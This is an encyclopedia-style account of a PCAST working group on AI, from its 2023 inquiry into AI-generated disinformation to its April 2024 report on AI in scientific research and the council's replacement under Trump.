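**Automatic detection.** Tian, Curl and Huang (2023), in *President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology Invitation for Public Input*, asked the group to consider requiring platforms to flag AI-generated content. They argued that people should know when they are dealing with AI. Because no single check is foolproof, they proposed several: limits on access to advanced models, stricter identity checks for accounts, tests of whether a person typed a post, and labels for readers.

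They also acknowledged drawbacks. Detectors sometimes mistake human writing for AI text, and they flag the work of non-native English speakers disproportionately often. Readers may stop noticing labels if they see too many. They therefore wanted an appeals process, and an "in dispute" label for cases where detection systems disagreed. They had an interest in the outcome, since Tian had developed GPTZero, a tool for detecting AI text, and the submission promoted one of its features.

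Public Knowledge wanted platforms to label AI content in paid advertising, including political ads, but to keep some discretion over everything else. It feared that some detection tools would lead platforms to remove too much, and noted that people often mistake parody for fact. This narrower rule seems safer given the error rates that Tian and his co-authors acknowledged, but it would miss most disinformation, which people spread without buying ads.

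On the fourth question, about noise in politics, the American Statistical Association thought the volume of AI-generated material was less of a problem than the lack of trusted information. It proposed "integrity scores" that would estimate how likely a news outlet, news anchor or politician is to be accurate, and it wanted elected representatives to lead the effort. It did not discuss the danger of politicians rating the journalists who report on them.

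Public Knowledge warned that AI could flood public consultations, imitate human lobbyists and distort politicians' view of public opinion, and that those with the most money would benefit most. It said AI could also help ordinary citizens write to officials and help agencies sort the comments they receive.

Kreps and Kriner's results support Public Knowledge here. Integrity scores measure accuracy, but a letter to a legislator usually expresses an opinion. The important question is whether a real constituent holds that opinion, which an accuracy score cannot determine.

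**Learning to spot fakes.** The Computing Community Consortium wanted to teach people from a young age to be sceptical of what they see online, and stressed that academic researchers could study the problem over the long term and without bias. The statisticians thought a flood of disinformation might make people more careful, as earlier online scams had, but they also wanted easy fact-checking tools.

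But scepticism can also harm people who share genuine material. The Center for Democracy & Technology reported that journalists, whistleblowers and human rights defenders already found it harder to convince people that such material was real. It therefore wanted public institutions to make themselves easier to trust. It had found that only one in four official election websites used the government's .gov domain, which left the rest easier to imitate.

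Public Knowledge gave the least technical answer. It argued that supporting local news was the most important way to secure trustworthy information, because disinformation fills the gap when local reporting disappears. It backed tax credits for newsrooms that hire local reporters and for small businesses that advertise with those newsrooms. It opposed a rival bill that would let news organisations bargain jointly with large platforms, saying the bill would entrench the biggest companies and create few new jobs for reporters.

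## How did its task change, and how did it end?

The working group started with AI-generated disinformation and finished with a report on AI in scientific research. Its task formally changed on 30 October 2023, when Biden asked PCAST for such a report in an executive order. The council had already discussed the subject with him.

### The September briefing

Biden met PCAST at the Fairmont hotel in San Francisco on 27 September 2023. *Pool Reports of September 27, 2023* (Collins, 2023) lists 14 council members as participants. Six belonged to the working group: Greene, Tao, Banovetz, Horvitz, Levin and Perlmutter. Of these six, only Horvitz worked for an AI vendor. The working group's other members from AI vendors, Dally, Su and Venables, were not on the list.

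Biden said he wanted to discuss AI and access to good health care. According to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden Before Meeting with the President's Council of Advisors* (2023), he had just heard that AI "has the potential to transform research". He said foreign leaders kept asking him about AI, and that the heads of the main AI developers differed vastly over its potential and its dangers. He also promised executive action "this fall". The press left before the discussion began.

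His remark about research suggests that PCAST's attention had shifted before the order. When he met the council in April, his public comments were mostly about product safety, privacy and the harm done by social media. Prabhakar's later account also fits a shift. She said in April 2024, according to PCAST's minutes, that the council had met Biden in 2023 to discuss how AI was transforming research, but she did not say which meeting she meant.

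### What the October order asked for

The October 2023 order, Executive Order 14110, covered far more than science. Biden required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. He also told officials to ease visa rules for AI experts, explain how patent law applies to inventions made with AI, and consult the public about models whose weights anyone can download. Prabhakar described the order as a way to manage AI's risks under existing law and prepare to use the technology for the public's benefit.

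PCAST's task is in section 5.2(h), among the provisions on innovation. In the Federal Register text, Biden gave the council 180 days to send him and publish a report on AI's potential role "in research aimed at tackling major societal and global challenges". PCAST also had to discuss what might hinder the effective use of AI in research and which practices would keep that use responsible.

The 180 days ended on Saturday 27 April 2024. PCAST approved the report on Tuesday 23 April and released it on Monday 29 April, the first working day after the deadline.

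The new task was much narrower. The launch notice had listed research as one of several benefits of generative AI, and none of its five questions to the public concerned research. In the report, PCAST left national security, jobs, intellectual property, education, criminal justice and the authenticity of images and video to other work under the order. Greene and Tao's slides described AI's effects outside research as "beyond the scope of this report".

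In another respect the task grew, because the order concerned AI in general and not only generative AI. The group's name also changed, to "Working group on AI" in the slides and "Working Group on Artificial Intelligence" in the report. The broader task may explain the new name, but neither document gives a reason for it.

### What became of the disinformation inquiry

The group did not drop its first subject at once. PCAST's report lists 18 outside experts whom it formally consulted, and at least five of them had more to offer on faked media than on laboratory science:

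- Hany Farid, of the University of California, Berkeley, studies how to detect manipulated images.
- Robert Chesney, a law professor at the University of Texas at Austin, has written about deepfakes.
- Andy Parsons ran Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes content provenance.
- Andrew Jenks, of Microsoft, and Jatin Aythora, head of research and development at the BBC, worked for organisations that were developing provenance standards.

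The group also spoke to Justin Vail, the White House adviser on democracy and civic participation, whose work was closely related to PCAST's question about access to elected representatives.

These names suggest that the inquiry continued after May 2023, but they do not show for how long because PCAST did not date the consultations. PCAST also noted that the experts had not reviewed drafts and did not necessarily endorse the report.

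No PCAST letter or report on AI-generated disinformation is known. In the report's acknowledgements, PCAST named government staff, a research institute and several scientists, but not the organisations that answered its public request.

The most likely explanation is that Biden assigned much of the subject to other officials in section 4.5 of the order. They were to write guidance on tools that authenticate digital content and detect synthetic content. The director of the Office of Management and Budget would then tell agencies how to label and authenticate the material they publish. Prabhakar was promoting this work by December 2023, when she told a conference that citizens should be able to know whether an image or video really came from their government (Fortune, 2023). A separate PCAST study would have partly overlapped with this work while the group was working to a six-month deadline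 on another task.

The public saw no conclusions from the inquiry, but the group may still have used what it learned. Members could pass on advice informally, and Prabhakar both co-chaired PCAST and ran OSTP.

The April 2024 report raises some of the same concerns about provenance, but for scientists and their data rather than voters and the news. PCAST warned that AI could flood journals with poor articles, but suggested that AI tools could help editors find manipulated images and plagiarism. It wanted researchers to label synthetic data permanently so that nobody would mistake it for real observations. It also expected developers to build tools that trace a model's output back to its sources.

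### The vote of 23 April 2024

Tao and Greene presented the report at the livestreamed meeting. The cover of their slides is dated 23 April 2023, which must be a misprint, since the slides describe an order that Biden signed six months later.

Several council members asked who would benefit from AI in research. Andrea Goldsmith, Princeton's dean of engineering, wanted to know how researchers without large computing budgets could take part. Tao pointed to NAIRR, but Goldsmith replied that even writing proposals for computing time can be difficult. Tao thought shared, pretrained models would eventually help, because individual researchers would need far less computing power to use them.

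Members of the working group did not all sound equally confident about AI. Press described asking a language model to write code for analysing census data. When he then asked how to check the results for bias, the model wrote another program to do so. Press concluded that current AI tools were ethically neutral and could check their own work without the pride a human author might have. One example is weak support for that view, and the report warned that biased training data can produce biased output. Perlmutter worried more about users than about the tools. He said AI could leave people "armed but dangerous", able to produce what looks like real analysis but answers the wrong question.

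PCAST then voted unanimously to accept the report. One member of the public, Brien Seeley, had two minutes to comment, but according to the meeting minutes he spoke after the vote.

### What PCAST recommended

PCAST set three goals for AI in science: to empower human scientists, use AI responsibly and share AI resources. It made five recommendations, which the slides group under these goals.

| Goal | Recommendation | Example |
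|---|---|---|
| Share resources | Expand existing efforts to share basic AI resources widely and fairly | Full funding for NAIRR |
| Share resources | Give approved researchers wider, secure access to federal data | Defence satellite data to improve wildfire prediction |
| Use AI responsibly | Adopt principles of responsible, transparent and trustworthy use at every stage of research | Plans in which researchers assess the risks of their AI tools |
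| Empower scientists | Support AI research that brings together universities, companies and government laboratories | Joint work on a model of a whole human cell |
| Empower scientists | Encourage new ways of using AI in scientific work | Professional credit for preparing a good data set |

Most of these are general policy directions rather than specific measures. Even the recommendation on plans for responsible use was weaker in the report than in the presentation. According to the slides, funding agencies "should require" the plans, but the report, as McKenzie described it, proposed that agencies consider requiring them.

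Agencies can protect people's privacy by adding random noise to records or by giving researchers artificial data with similar statistical properties. With its recommendation on federal data, PCAST warned that such methods could greatly reduce leaks of private information but could not prevent them completely.

Full funding for NAIRR was the most concrete proposal because it had a plan and a cost estimate. The NAIRR task force had estimated that the resource would need about $500 million a year in federal funding for six years, plus contributions from others. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot on 24 January 2024, within the 90 days set by Biden's October order. But Congress had not given NAIRR dedicated funding by the time of PCAST's report, and Tao told the council that the pilot was running on donated resources.

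PCAST thought the pilot was too small. The computing power and models it gave researchers were not on the scale of those at leading companies or in comparable programmes abroad. Britain, for example, was spending £300 million on its own AI research resource. PCAST saw particular promise in using NAIRR to develop smaller models, which cost less to run but are powerful enough for much research.

On 6 May 2024, OSTP, NSF and PCAST held an event to mark both the report and the first awards under the pilot, according to the White House's *Readout OSTP NSF PCAST Event on Opportunities at the AI Research Frontier* (2024). The awards gave researchers access to the pilot but did not provide the long-term funding PCAST wanted, which only Congress could supply. PCAST described the pilot as a two-year project, which put its original end date in January 2026.

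### What PCAST thought AI could do

PCAST was enthusiastic about what AI could do for science, but it judged the generative AI of 2024 "far too unreliable" to run continuously without human oversight, especially in scientific work, where results must be accurate and repeatable. It also found these tools "quite weak" at true creativity, analysis and high-level strategic thinking. It therefore wanted scientists to check AI output by other means, such as experiments, simulations and formal verification.

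PCAST also predicted that people would go on directing research even after developers moved beyond the language models of the day. It thought expert supervision of automated laboratories would remain essential "for decades to come". It expected AI to search large data sets and handle routine work, while scientists drew high-level conclusions from much less data, an ability PCAST called uniquely human.

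If AI began to supply the main ideas in research while people only checked them, that would be evidence against PCAST's predictions, but not against what it said about the tools of 2024. Mathematics is a likely place for this shift to happen first, because formal verification can establish whether an argument is correct.

Predictions in materials science are harder to check, so the case for human involvement is stronger there. Tao pointed out in April 2024 that a new material must still pass laboratory tests, however good the prediction. In its report, PCAST gave the example of company researchers who had used AI to design millions of new materials, nearly half a million of them probably stable enough to make. But Greene doubted that such discoveries would help in her own field.

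PCAST's advice to combine AI with independent checks depends less on forecasts, because even a much better model can make mistakes. PCAST also said that human scientists *should* direct research, which is a view about the purpose of science that better AI does not refute.

### Did the group influence policy?

OSTP published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights seven months before the group existed, so the group cannot have shaped it. The Blueprint instead influenced PCAST, which suggested it and the NIST risk framework as models for researchers' plans on responsible AI use.

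It is harder to tell whether the group influenced the October 2023 order. The group had five months to offer ideas before Biden signed it, and several of its members met him in September. At the April 2024 meeting, Prabhakar mentioned PCAST's discussion with Biden, then the White House's actions on AI, then the order, but she did not say that the council's advice had led to any part of it. Officials were already drafting the order by the September briefing, and the White House had secured promises on watermarking from companies in July.

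The clause about PCAST is the one the council is most likely to have influenced. Biden heard from the council about AI's potential in research, and five weeks later he asked it for a report on that subject. The council may have proposed the task, or White House staff may have already chosen it and arranged the briefing to match. Prabhakar's two roles make it difficult to tell which happened.

The group has a weaker claim to credit for the NAIRR pilot. Biden ordered the pilot "consistent with past recommendations of the NAIRR Task Force", and it began three months before PCAST published its report, which argued for expanding the programme.

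### The end of Biden's PCAST

The April 2024 report is the group's only known report. President Donald Trump rescinded the October 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, but PCAST had completed its task under the order nine months earlier. On 23 January he signed Executive Order 14177, which revoked the order creating Biden's PCAST and established a new council with the same name. It is unclear exactly when the working group stopped work, but it could not have continued after Biden's council ended.

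Trump appointed the new council's first 13 members in March 2026, with room for up to 24. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that its co-chairs would be David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP. *Billionaires, chip makers and one physicist* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) lists Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and the Google co-founder Sergey Brin among the members. *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist* (Garisto, 2026) pointed out how few researchers Trump had chosen. Lisa Su is the only member of Biden's council to return, and so the only one from the working group. In October 2026, NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* (2026) reported that a panel known as the Super Intelligence Force would ask the new council to evaluate concerns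 about AI.
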